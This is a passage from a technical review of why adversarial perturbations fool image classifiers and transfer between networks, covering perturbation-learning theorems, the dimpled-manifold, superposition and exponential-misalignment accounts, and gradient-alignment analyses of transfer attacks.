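where $\xi_n$ is a remainder left over from the random starting weights. The sum can grow in proportion to $T_f\sqrt{d}$, while the length of the remainder is bounded apart from logarithmic factors. Longer training and more inputs therefore bring the perturbation closer to a sum of training images. Unlike in the orthogonal case, the perturbation differs from image to image, since training images similar to $x_n$ have larger factors.

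Kumano and colleagues say that a single perturbation may contain information about the entire training set, and that no information is lost in special cases, such as when the images are orthogonal. In ordinary data, many labelled images partly cancel when they are summed in the perturbation, leaving mainly a difference between the classes. That difference is enough for the argument that a network can learn to classify clean images from perturbations.

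The theorem on perturbation learning says when the new network $g$ makes the same prediction as the source network $f$. In one version, the new network trains on the perturbations alone, without any images beneath them. With random target labels, the relevant functions are

$$\hat f(z) = \frac1N\sum_n y_n\Phi(x_n,z)\langle x_n,z\rangle,$$

$$\hat g(z) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_n \Phi(r_n,z)\sum_k y_k\Phi(x_n,x_k)\langle x_k,z\rangle,$$

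where $r_n$ is the perturbation of image $n$. These are simplified forms of the two networks' scores. If the network is wide enough, then for any input $z$ the predictions agree with high probability when three conditions hold:

$$|\hat f(z)| > \tilde O\Big(1+\frac1{T_f}\Big),$$

$$|\hat g(z)| > \tilde O\Big(\frac1{T_f}+\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}\Big(\frac1{T_g}+\frac1{\sqrt N}\Big)\Big),$$

$$\text{sign}\,\hat f(z) = \text{sign}\,\hat g(z).$$

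The symbol $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The two inequalities require $z$ to be far enough from both decision boundaries that the remainders don't change the sign. The last condition requires the simplified scores to agree in sign. If Φ were the same for every pair of inputs, they would agree because both would be positive multiples of $\sum_k y_k\langle x_k,z\rangle$. In general, agreement is more likely when $z$ consistently resembles the images of one class and when γ is large.

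When the perturbations are added to the training images, the theorem has the same structure, but $1/\sqrt N$ in the second condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_n(\langle x_n,z\rangle+1)^2}.$$

The contribution of the randomly labelled images can grow in proportion to $d/\sqrt N$, so learning from perturbed images needs more examples than learning from perturbations alone. With ε proportional to $\sqrt d$, which allows a constant change per pixel, a larger input dimension $d$ helps to satisfy the conditions. More images, longer training and larger perturbations also help, but none is sufficient by itself.

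With the loss $\ell(s)=s$, every image also has the same weight in the gradient, whatever its label, so mislabelled images do not gain extra influence. However, this loss has no minimum, and classifiers do not normally use it. Kumano and colleagues also state another version of the theorem for other losses and any choice of target labels.

A rough calculation shows that flipped labels are still hard to explain with this theory. If Φ were constant and the classes were the same size, the visible images and the perturbations would push the new network in exactly opposite directions. The perturbations would have the stronger effect only if ε exceeded half the distance between the average images of the two classes.

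The theorem holds for any data, but only for test inputs that meet its conditions, and it does not establish how many will. For those inputs, it guarantees only that the new network will agree with the source network, which may be wrong. If the source network classifies clean images well, and most of them meet the conditions, the new network will classify them well too. Wallace could accept this as a theorem about one network passing on what it has learned to another. The theorem supports the feature account because what passes between the networks is a sum of labelled training images, and so depends on the data.

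For their main illustration, Kumano and colleagues used 1,000 artificial examples. Each coordinate had a mean of 0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. They trained new ReLU networks on perturbations alone, with ε = 0.01, and varied the number of input coordinates from 10 to 100 and the number of hidden units from 1 to 1,000. More input coordinates brought the new network's predictions closer to the source network's, and more hidden units made the agreement more stable. About 100 hidden units were enough, far fewer than the theorem requires.

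This is the weak-clues model with stronger clues. The test is favourable because the best classifier for such data relies only on the difference between the class averages, and the perturbations contain that difference. Class averages of photographs are blurry, and a classifier based on them performs poorly, so a successful network must use something more complicated.

### From simple to deep networks

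Neither theory covers deep convolutional networks, which made up most of the networks in the perturbation-learning experiments. Making the networks wider does not solve this problem, because lazy training assumes that the hidden units hardly change, while deep networks are thought to succeed partly because their hidden layers learn new features. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis captures only low-level features, namely the training images themselves, while deep networks typically respond to higher-level properties of an image.

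Extending the argument to deep networks would require showing that perturbations computed on a deep network consistently change the higher-level features that distinguish the classes, and that a new network learns to use the same features. In the simple networks, both steps follow from a formula for the decision boundary, but no such formula is available for a trained ResNet. The gradient in a deep network can also change direction from one image to the next, so perturbations with the same target class may not add up as they do in the proofs. Other explanations of the experiments therefore remain possible, such as the dimpled-manifold model, which attributes adversarial examples to the way the decision boundary bends around the training images.

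A smaller gap between the theory and practice is that the theory assumes gradient flow, while real training uses steps of finite size. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU* (2023) notes that much less research has examined which solutions finite steps favour. It studies ordinary gradient descent on nearly orthogonal data, and its results could make the flat-boundary argument more realistic for shallow networks but would not extend it to deep ones.

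## Are perturbations features of the data or defects of one network?

Adversarial perturbations can be features of the data or defects of one network. Standard attacks such as PGD often find perturbations that carry features of the target class. With a modified attack, Nakkiran found perturbations within the same size limits that fool one network but rarely fool others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Other critics explain adversarial examples by mislabelled training data, the shape of the decision boundary or the way networks store information. These explanations mostly concern why small perturbations work, not what they contain.

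### Perturbations that fool only one network

A gradient step towards "aeroplane" may make a photograph of a dog slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Any other network that associates blue with aeroplanes will respond to the same change. Nakkiran wanted to keep the part of each step that exploits quirks of the source network and cancel the part that would also affect other networks.

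He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the source network $f$, and then ten more, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from different random starting weights. For an image with correct label $y$ and target class $t$, his attack minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y).$$

The first term is the ordinary targeted attack. The second keeps the ten other networks confident in the correct class. At each step, the attack adds the gradients of the two terms and moves the image in the opposite direction:

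$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k - \alpha\Big(\nabla_x L(f,x^k,t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \nabla_x L(f_i,x^k,y)\Big)\Big).$$

Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had not been used to make them, and counted an attack as successful only if the network predicted the target class. He also repeated the fixed-target version of perturbation learning, in which each image is labeled with the class after its own. The perturbation limits were 8/255 for L∞ and 2.5 for L2.

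| Attack | Fools the source network | Fools a new network | Perturbation learning: correct labels | Perturbation learning: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The modified attack still fooled the source network almost every time, but targeted transfer nearly disappeared. A network trained on the modified L∞ examples classified 2.5% of clean test images correctly, below the 10% expected from guessing. It had learned to recognise the visible objects and give them the shifted labels.

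The second term of the loss also rewards changes that make the ten other networks more confident in the original class, so a perturbed dog may carry extra features of "dog". In perturbation learning, those features would strengthen the link between dogs and the wrong label. The experiment therefore shows that a perturbation can fool a network without carrying learnable features of the target class, but these perturbations may still carry features of the original class. Nakkiran mentioned another version that would avoid this problem by subtracting the ten networks' average gradient towards the target class. He found that it worked well for small perturbations, but used the first version because it was easier to optimise at larger limits.

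In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues said they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing defects such as overfitting would therefore not make networks robust. This claim is narrower than the one in the original paper's abstract, where Ilyas and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed to the presence of *non-robust features*". Nakkiran's results are compatible with the narrower claim but not with the claim that features explain every adversarial example.

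Engstrom and colleagues thought the results supported their account, because the perturbations that did not transfer also taught a new network nothing useful. In their reply, they said that networks trained with fixed targets rely more on the perturbations than on the visible features, as in their own experiment. This was true of Nakkiran's L2 results with ordinary PGD (33.2% against 27.3%), but in his L∞ results the visible features had more influence (40.4% against 23.7%).

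### How common are the two kinds?

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reproduces Nakkiran's result and calls adversarial examples that do not use features of the data "adversarial bugs". It also reports a second difference between the two kinds, found by applying the random changes used in training, such as flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, to images that were already perturbed. After ordinary PGD with an L∞ limit of 16/255, the attacked network still predicted the target class for 95.1% of the altered images. After Nakkiran's method, it predicted the target class for only 3.9% and the correct class for 85.7%. The perturbations that fool a single network therefore seem to depend on an exact arrangement of pixels, while ordinary ones survive these changes, as the real contents of a photograph do.

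To estimate how many ordinary adversarial examples are bugs, the researchers trained four more copies of each attacked network from different starting weights. They measured how far the perturbation moved the copies' average output, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then divided this by the typical distance between the copies' outputs for clean images of the two classes. A result near 1 means that the perturbation changes the output about as much as replacing the image with one from the other class, and a result near 0 means that it barely changes the output.

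On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the successful examples were bugs when the limit on perturbation size was very small. With larger limits, PGD mostly found perturbations that also changed the copies' outputs. The researchers suggest that bugs often need a smaller perturbation, but that gradients tend to lead to features once the limit allows them, because features had the most influence on the loss during training. They expect real examples to fall on a continuum between the two.

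This measure counts a perturbation as using features when it affects other networks. It is a reasonable way to sort examples, because Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations also failed to teach a new network. But it cannot independently confirm that features cause transfer, because it assumes that any perturbation that transfers uses features. Networks could share a defect unrelated to the data, and the measure would count perturbations that exploit it as using features.

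### Fragile networks from robust data

Nakkiran's second example is a set of images that are all black or all white, with slight noise. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, the noise changes each of the 3,072 values by up to 0.1. He gave 10% of the images the wrong label. Average brightness perfectly separates the black images from the white ones. An L∞ perturbation would have to change every value by about 0.9 or more to fool a simple classifier based on average brightness.

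He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these squares until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01, half a percent of the range from black to white, was enough to change its prediction for almost every test image. The same network was robust if he stopped training after one pass through the data. By then it had found the sensible decision boundary, and it became fragile as it fitted the wrong labels. A network that labels one white square "black" and nearly identical squares "white" must change its output steeply over a short distance.

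Nakkiran argued that this data has no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. He did not use Ilyas and colleagues' definition, which he considered empty because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on all the data. For example, a function could equal +1 for white squares and −1 for black ones when every pixel is within the range that the noise allows, but have the opposite sign when any pixel is outside it. On squares from the dataset, this function is as useful as brightness. But at least one of the 3,072 values in a square almost always lies within 0.01 of the edge of its range, so a tiny perturbation can reverse the function's sign. The function therefore meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, although it is fragile only because of how someone chose to define it for inputs outside the data.

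This objection goes further than Goh's mixtures of useful and useless features, because it means the definition alone cannot distinguish a property of the data from a peculiarity of the network. The case for the feature account therefore depends on experiments such as perturbation learning. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the squares as a neat demonstration that overfitting can cause adversarial examples. They added that the same networks stay robust on the squares without label noise or overfitting, which fits their view that the training data contributes to adversarial examples.

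### A theorem about mislabelled data

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved that fitting random label errors makes any classifier vulnerable if there is enough data. They define adversarial risk as the share of inputs that have a point within distance ρ to which the classifier gives a label other than the input's correct one. Suppose that $N$ balls of radius ρ/2 are enough to cover the region where the data lie, and that each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples $m$ satisfies

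$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4. With 100 balls, 10% label noise and δ = 0.01, about 79,000 examples are enough.

In the proof, any two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart. With enough training examples, each ball that holds a substantial share of the data will contain a mislabelled one. The classifier has fitted the wrong label, so an attacker can move any other input of the same class in the ball to the mislabelled point. Unlike an earlier theorem by Sanyal and colleagues, this one doesn't need the data to lie in dense balls that each contain a single class. It also makes no assumption about the type of classifier or how it was trained.

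For images, however, the number of balls is enormous. Paleka and Sanyal estimated that the theorem would need more than $10^{784}$ MNIST digits for ρ = 0.2, whereas in experiments, label noise had a strong effect with 50,000. They also proved that no general theorem can close this gap in sample size, because for some data a classifier can fit exponentially many noisy labels and remain robust. A better explanation must therefore consider which solutions real networks tend to learn.

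The same gap appears with Nakkiran's squares. Two white squares usually differ by almost 0.2 in at least one pixel, about 20 times the perturbation that fooled his network, so no mislabelled training square was close enough for the attacker to reach. The theorem's mechanism therefore cannot have caused the failure, which more likely came from the steepness of the trained network.

Label noise is also an unlikely explanation for most adversarial examples in photographs. Paleka and Sanyal's experiments suggest that human labelling mistakes harm robustness less than the same number of random errors. And if perturbations worked by moving images close to mislabelled examples, there would be no reason to expect that a new network could learn the correct classes from them.

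### A boundary that clings to the images

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a geometric account. Like Tanay and Griffin, they picture natural images as lying on or near a thin sheet, which they call the image manifold. In their example, photographs of cats and of guacamole are scattered across it.

According to Shamir and colleagues, training produces a decision boundary that lies almost against the image sheet, rather than a wall that cuts through it between the two kinds of photograph. In an early "clinging" phase, the boundary moves close to the sheet. In a slower "dimpling" phase, it develops shallow dents that pass just below the cats and just above the guacamole. Because the network is evaluated only on natural images, it can use the directions that lead off the sheet. Its output changes steeply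 along those directions, so gentle bends in the boundary are enough to separate the classes. Up close, the boundary resembles the tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin described.

An attacker only has to push an image a short way off the sheet to cross the boundary. This push is roughly perpendicular to any direction that leads from cats to guacamole, which explains why the perturbation looks like noise rather than guacamole.

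The model also gives an explanation of perturbation learning with two classes. Suppose the image sheet has height 0 and the network labels everything above its boundary "cat" and everything below it "guacamole". The boundary lies at −ε near the cats and at +ε near the guacamole. The attack moves each cat down to −2ε and each picture of guacamole up to +2ε.

A new network trains on the moved images with their target labels. It has to put its boundary above the moved cats, which have the label "guacamole", and below the moved guacamole. If it leaves a gap of ε in each case, the boundary is at −ε near the cats and +ε near the guacamole, where the first network had it. A clean cat at height 0 is above this boundary, so the new network labels it correctly.

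The argument works as long as the gap is smaller than 2ε. With a larger gap, the clean images would be on the wrong side. Shamir and colleagues illustrate the argument with a schematic drawing that has one direction off the sheet, whereas CIFAR-10 images have thousands. The drawing doesn't explain why bends learned around the training images would extend in the right direction to new photographs. Shamir and colleagues also name transfer between different networks as the main problem their model leaves open.

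### What the dimpled-manifold tests measured

Shamir and colleagues ran the main tests of the model themselves. In artificial data with two or three dimensions, they watched the boundary move close to the data and then form dimples. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary. As the model predicts, this distance fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further, although it was already small at the start.

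They also split PGD perturbations into parts along and perpendicular to the image sheet. They approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. In their examples, the perpendicular part looked like noise and was nearly enough to change the prediction by itself. The part along the sheet was small and had almost no effect on the prediction, but it was recognisable. When the attack turned an 8 into a 2, for example, this part darkened the strokes that close the 8's two loops. When they restricted the whole attack to the sheet, it needed much larger changes and produced visible features of the target class.

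These tests support the geometric picture, but they do not settle whether perturbations carry features. If every natural image lay exactly on the sheet, its height would be zero whatever its class, so a classifier could not use height to distinguish clean images. A perturbation would then exploit the network's behavior away from the sheet, where there are no natural images. If perturbations do carry features, clean images of the target class already contain some of the pattern that the attacker adds.

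Real images do not lie exactly on the manifold that an autoencoder finds. The autoencoder compresses images mainly by discarding fine detail, as Shamir and colleagues point out. If this detail differs between classes, the directions that their test counts as "off the manifold" can still carry class information. Shamir and colleagues associate these directions with non-robust features and describe the two accounts as complementary. A sharper test would be to train a network on only the part of each clean image that the autoencoder discards. If the network could classify new images, the directions perpendicular to the manifold would contain useful features.

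### Exponential misalignment

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) looked beyond the neighbourhood of natural images and asked how large a set of images a network would confidently assign to a class. They called this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. On CIFAR-10, it contains every possible image to which the network gives the class a probability above 90%.

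To sample it, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was confident enough. They then measured how many directions the samples spread out in, mainly with the participation ratio. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$, the ratio is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The ratio equals 1 if all the variation is along a single line and equals the number of inputs if the samples vary equally in every direction. The table compares it with the ratio for natural images of one class.

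| Network | Inputs | Network's images | Natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, descriptions of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

For CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, the set contains images whose match to a description exceeds a threshold. A second measure of dimension gave lower figures, but still far above those for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a network confidently classifies vastly more images as cats than a person would. Most of the samples look like noise. Some look like a dog, a deer or a horse, but only for the most robust networks and the classes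 with the lowest dimensions.

Their explanation of adversarial examples is that a set with so many dimensions passes close to almost every image. In a simplified model, where the set is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$ dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random image is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the typical radius. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid goes from few dimensions to all of them. A distance of √50, or about 7, is still much longer than any perturbation within an L∞ limit of 8/255, so the simplified model shows the trend without accounting for the tiny perturbations that fool real networks.

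Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. More robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and those sets were further from random images. Part of this correlation may come from the sampling method. Random noise already varies in every direction, so if a slight change is enough to make a network confident, the samples will keep nearly all the dimensions of the noise. The short distance would then explain the high measured dimension. The comparison also cannot show whether lowering the dimension would make a network robust, since adversarial training could cause both the lower dimension and the greater robustness.

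They object to the claim that non-robust features are the only cause of adversarial examples, because robust networks compress their whole set of accepted images. The objection has some force, since a network that merely stopped using a feature would accept images with any value of that feature, which would not make the set smaller. But Engstrom and colleagues had already given up that claim. The new measurements are also weak evidence about what a perturbation contains. For CLIP, a meaningless string of letters gave a set with about as many dimensions as real descriptions did, so high dimension is not a sign of class information. It is an alternative to the feature account for explaining why adversarial examples are so close to ordinary images, but it cannot by itself explain perturbation learning, in which a network trained on perturbed, mislabelled images learns the correct classes.

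### Interference between features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a more direct rival explanation, based on the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, but there are too many features for all the directions to be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their effects on a chosen feature add up.

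On this account, a perturbation towards "horse" may consist mostly of features unrelated to horses that interfere with the network's horse feature. This would explain why it looks like noise. Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units. When they made the features sparser, the networks used more superposition and, with one exception, became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the superposition.

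Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, so they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations as combinations of a few features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones. This is consistent with robust networks having less superposition, but, as Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, it does not show that superposition made the ordinary networks vulnerable.

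One explanation of perturbation learning is that the perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful computations, but this explanation needs another step. If the features in the perturbation are unrelated to horses, a new network that learns to associate them with "horse" should not get better at classifying clean photographs, unless its own features interfere in a similar way or the perturbation also contains real horse features.

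### Features that only some learners use

Li and colleagues question whether features that mainly help supervised classifiers are real. They used three self-supervised methods: contrastive learning (matching altered copies of an image), masked image modelling (filling in hidden patches) and diffusion (removing noise).

Li and colleagues used the original study's procedures to make one set of images with robust features and another with non-robust features. They trained a network on each set with each of four training methods. For the self-supervised methods, they also trained a linear classifier on the network's outputs and tested it on ordinary images. They divided the accuracy by what the same method reached with the original images, and took the lowest of the four ratios as the usefulness of that set's features across methods.

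On CIFAR-10, this minimum was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. In similar terms, the supervised results of Ilyas and colleagues are 0.854 and 0.823, so the two kinds of feature differ much more when the comparison includes self-supervised learning. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the non-robust ratio was 0.645 for supervised learning and 0.141 for the diffusion model.

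They also reversed the experiment by taking non-robust features from networks trained with the self-supervised methods. The table gives the accuracy of each method on CIFAR-10 after training on those features.

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked images | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked images | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
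| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each set of features worked best with the method that had produced it, though the margin was tiny for masked images.

Adversarial examples showed a similar pattern, transferring well between supervised networks with different designs but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the designs were the same. In one test, an attack on the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. But the choice of attack accounts for part of this difference. When Li and colleagues simplified the contrastive attack to just push the network's internal representation away from that of the clean image, accuracy fell to 33.2%. They concluded that the distinction between the methods is not absolute.

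These results do not refute the feature account of Ilyas and colleagues, who require only that a feature correlate with the correct label. Training without labels gives a network little pressure to learn very faint patterns. For example, a network trained to fill in missing patches can reduce its loss far more by predicting shapes and colours. Contrastive learning also uses strong random alterations that may destroy fine patterns. The features may therefore score low partly because they are faint, and not only because they carry little meaning.

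Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker plants in training images so that a network associates it with a class. The two are similar in that both can determine a prediction, though a person can learn nothing about the object from either. But a planted pattern is absent from clean images, so it cannot help to classify them. Perturbation learning succeeds on clean images, so at least some of what the new network learns must be present in them.

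The results do narrow "feature" to mean a pattern that predicts labels in a particular dataset for networks trained on labels. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) likewise treats the findings as an obstacle to extending the theory beyond supervised learning. The task also matters, according to *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024), which studies classifiers that decide only whether an image belongs to one known class.

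### Superficial correlations

In another *Distill* comment, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks agreed that networks use predictive features that people do not notice, but said this was not a new principle. Researchers who study how data changes between training and deployment had long held that networks fail because they rely on superficial correlations. On this view, an adversarial perturbation is the worst case of such a change.

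In their main example, researchers had filtered ImageNet photographs so that only the finest detail remained and the pictures looked uniformly grey to a person. Networks trained and tested on these pictures still classified 50% of them correctly among 1,000 classes, so natural photographs contain class information in faint detail. This result supports the feature account and involves no attack or source network, so it avoids Wallace's objection about copied knowledge. It also makes it less plausible that the directions Shamir and colleagues call off-manifold contain no class information.

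Gilmer and Hendrycks concluded that making a network resistant to tiny perturbations may only replace one set of superficial correlations with another, a practical point that Ilyas and colleagues had not made. In one comparison they cited, adversarial training lowered accuracy on images with added fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. Gilmer and Hendrycks urged researchers to test networks on a much wider range of changes to images.

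Engstrom and colleagues agreed that networks should withstand more than small perturbations, and welcomed the filtered photographs as further evidence that networks use features people cannot see. They disagreed only about how familiar the idea had been. They said many researchers had regarded sensitivity to noise as a defect that better networks would no longer have, rather than as a result of learning useful features.

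If the broader view is right, non-robust features should be unreliable outside the data a network learned them from, and Mouton and colleagues found this with blurred and noisy medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that such features can also mislead a network on unaltered photographs. It identifies a set of ordinary test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features. This fits the original definition, because a feature that is useful on average can still mislead on individual images.

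## What decides whether a perturbation made on one network fools another?

A perturbation is more likely to transfer when the receiving network is sensitive to small changes and its loss gradient points in roughly the same direction as the source network's. The perturbation must also be large enough to reach the receiving network's decision boundary. A short calculation connecting these conditions predicts transfer well among small classifiers. General theorems about the probability of transfer guarantee much less. Experiments on an altered set of handwritten digits show that two accurate classifiers can both be vulnerable without sharing any weakness.

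### How far the receiving network's loss rises

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used the same straight-line approximation as the fast gradient sign method. Let $\hat g$ be the source network's loss gradient at an image and $g$ the receiving network's. Under an L2 limit, the best single step on the source network has length ε and points along $\hat g$. It raises the receiving network's loss by about

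$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|\,R, \qquad R = \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|\,\|g\|}.$$

The quantity $R$ is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If it is negative, the perturbation makes the receiving network more confident in the correct class. The length of the source network's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters.

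Suppose the perturbation has length ε = 0.5, the receiving network's gradient has length 5, and the alignment is 0.2. The loss rises by 0.5 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A perturbation made on the receiving network itself has an alignment of 1 and raises the loss by 2.5. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, with the gradient, so it changes the loss by only about 0.045. An alignment of 0.2 means the gradients are 78 degrees apart, yet the transferred perturbation is about 11 times as effective as random noise of the same length.

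Whether a rise of 0.5 changes the prediction depends on how confident the receiving network was. Demontis and colleagues worked with two classes and used minus the score for the correct class as the loss, so a classifier makes a mistake when its loss rises above zero. The transferred perturbation is therefore enough if the loss on the clean image is −0.4, but if it is −1, only the perturbation made on the receiving network succeeds. To have the same effect as a perturbation made on the receiving network, a transferred one must be 1/$R$ times as long, where $R$ is the alignment, so an alignment of 0.2 requires a perturbation five times as long.

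Szegedy and colleagues' perturbations were only just large enough to fool the source network, which left no margin for imperfect alignment between networks. This helps to explain why they transferred so much better when enlarged. Demontis and colleagues instead used the full permitted perturbation size, ε, to make the source network as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

Under an L∞ limit, the attacker uses only the signs of $\hat g$, so transfer depends on how well the signs of the two networks' gradients agree, with each entry weighted by its absolute value in the receiving network's gradient. If entries with matching signs make up a share $a$ of the total weight, the transferred perturbation has $2a-1$ times the effect of a direct one. When $a = 0.6$, the ratio is again 0.2.

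The formula describes a single step, but PGD takes many. As the image moves, both networks' gradients can change direction, and later steps may follow features of the source network's loss that the receiving network's loss lacks.

### Testing the prediction

Demontis and colleagues identified three factors that affect transfer:

- **The size of the receiving network's gradient**, which is $\|g\|$ for an L2 limit. A larger gradient makes the network easier to fool, whatever the source.
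- **Gradient alignment** between the source and receiving networks.
- **The variability of the source network's loss**, which is the variance of the loss at a given point when the source network trains on different samples of the same data. If the loss varies a lot, the attack may climb to a peak that exists only in one trained copy.

Alignment can be compared across all kinds of source network. The other two factors can be compared only between models that use the same learning algorithm, because different algorithms can produce losses on different scales.

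Their main test used MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9. They trained source and receiving classifiers on separate sets of 5,900 images, tested them on 1,000 others, and repeated the experiment ten times. The classifiers included small neural networks and several simpler types, such as support vector machines (SVMs), which fit the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Each type had a weakly regularised version and a strongly regularised one.

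Across all pairs, alignment had a correlation of 0.99 with the similarity between the perturbations made on the two classifiers, as expected, because the attacks follow the gradients. A more demanding test was whether alignment correlated with the receiving classifier's error rate under transferred perturbations divided by its error rate under direct ones. At ε = 1, the correlation was 0.91, although the rank correlation was 0.72. The pairs all came from ten versions of classifier on one simple task, so they are far from independent.

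The alignments show how much regularisation matters. The table gives the average alignment between two classifiers of the same type and version that were trained on different images.

| Type of classifier | Weak regularisation | Strong regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Ridge classifier (another linear type) | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| SVM with a curved boundary | 0.67 | 0.87 |
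| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Two linear SVMs with the same design, task and data source had almost perpendicular gradients when weakly regularised, but their gradients pointed in nearly the same direction when strongly regularised. Perturbations made on strongly regularised models also transferred better on average, and Demontis and colleagues recommended these models to attackers who know nothing about the receiving network. Using adversarial training to make the source network slightly robust offers a related advantage.

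The same findings largely held for DREBIN, a collection of Android applications. Here the attacker adds up to 30 features to a malicious program to make it look legitimate. For deep networks, *Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) calls the sizes and cosine similarity of two networks' gradients a reliable predictor of transfer, using gradients of the outputs instead of the loss.

The approach stops working for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, because a tree's output changes only in jumps and so has no useful gradient. Yet perturbations made on most other classifiers gave random forests error rates of around 50% on the digits, even at ε = 1. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that chose between 8 and 9 by checking whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. When the attacker could change only a few features, as in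 the malware task, the forests were much more resistant because most of the trees were unaffected.

### What the theorems guarantee

The straight-line approximation can fail because gradients change from point to point. *TRS* (2021) limits the error by assuming that both networks are β-smooth, which means that moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the loss gradient by at most $\beta r$. The error is then at most $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$. With β = 4 and ε = 0.5, this bound is 0.5, as large as the predicted rise in the example above. An ordinary ReLU network has no finite β because its gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. The theorems therefore strictly apply only to networks with smooth activation functions.

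Smoothness matters because two networks with jagged enough decision boundaries can have perpendicular gradients at almost every point even when those boundaries run close together. Perturbations could then still transfer despite low gradient alignment at the clean image.

Let $F$ be the source network, $G$ the receiving network and $t$ the target class. Suppose that the attack fails on $F$ for at most a share α of images, and that the networks have clean error rates $e_F$ and $e_G$. Let $R_{\min}$ be the lowest alignment between them for any input and label. The probability $P$ of targeted transfer then satisfies

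$$P \ge (1-\alpha) - (e_F+e_G) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)+c_F(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\varepsilon}\sqrt{2-2R_{\min}}.$$

The constants compare losses before and after the attack:

$$c_F = \max_x \frac{\min_k L_F(x+\delta,k) - L_F(x,t) + \beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x L_F(x,t)\|},$$

$$c_G = \min_x \frac{\min_k L_G(x+\delta,k) - L_G(x,t) - \beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x L_G(x,t)\|}.$$

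The bound rises with alignment and falls as β grows, because a larger β increases $c_F$ and reduces $c_G$. *TRS* concludes that a guarantee of transfer is stronger when the gradients are more similar and the networks are smoother.

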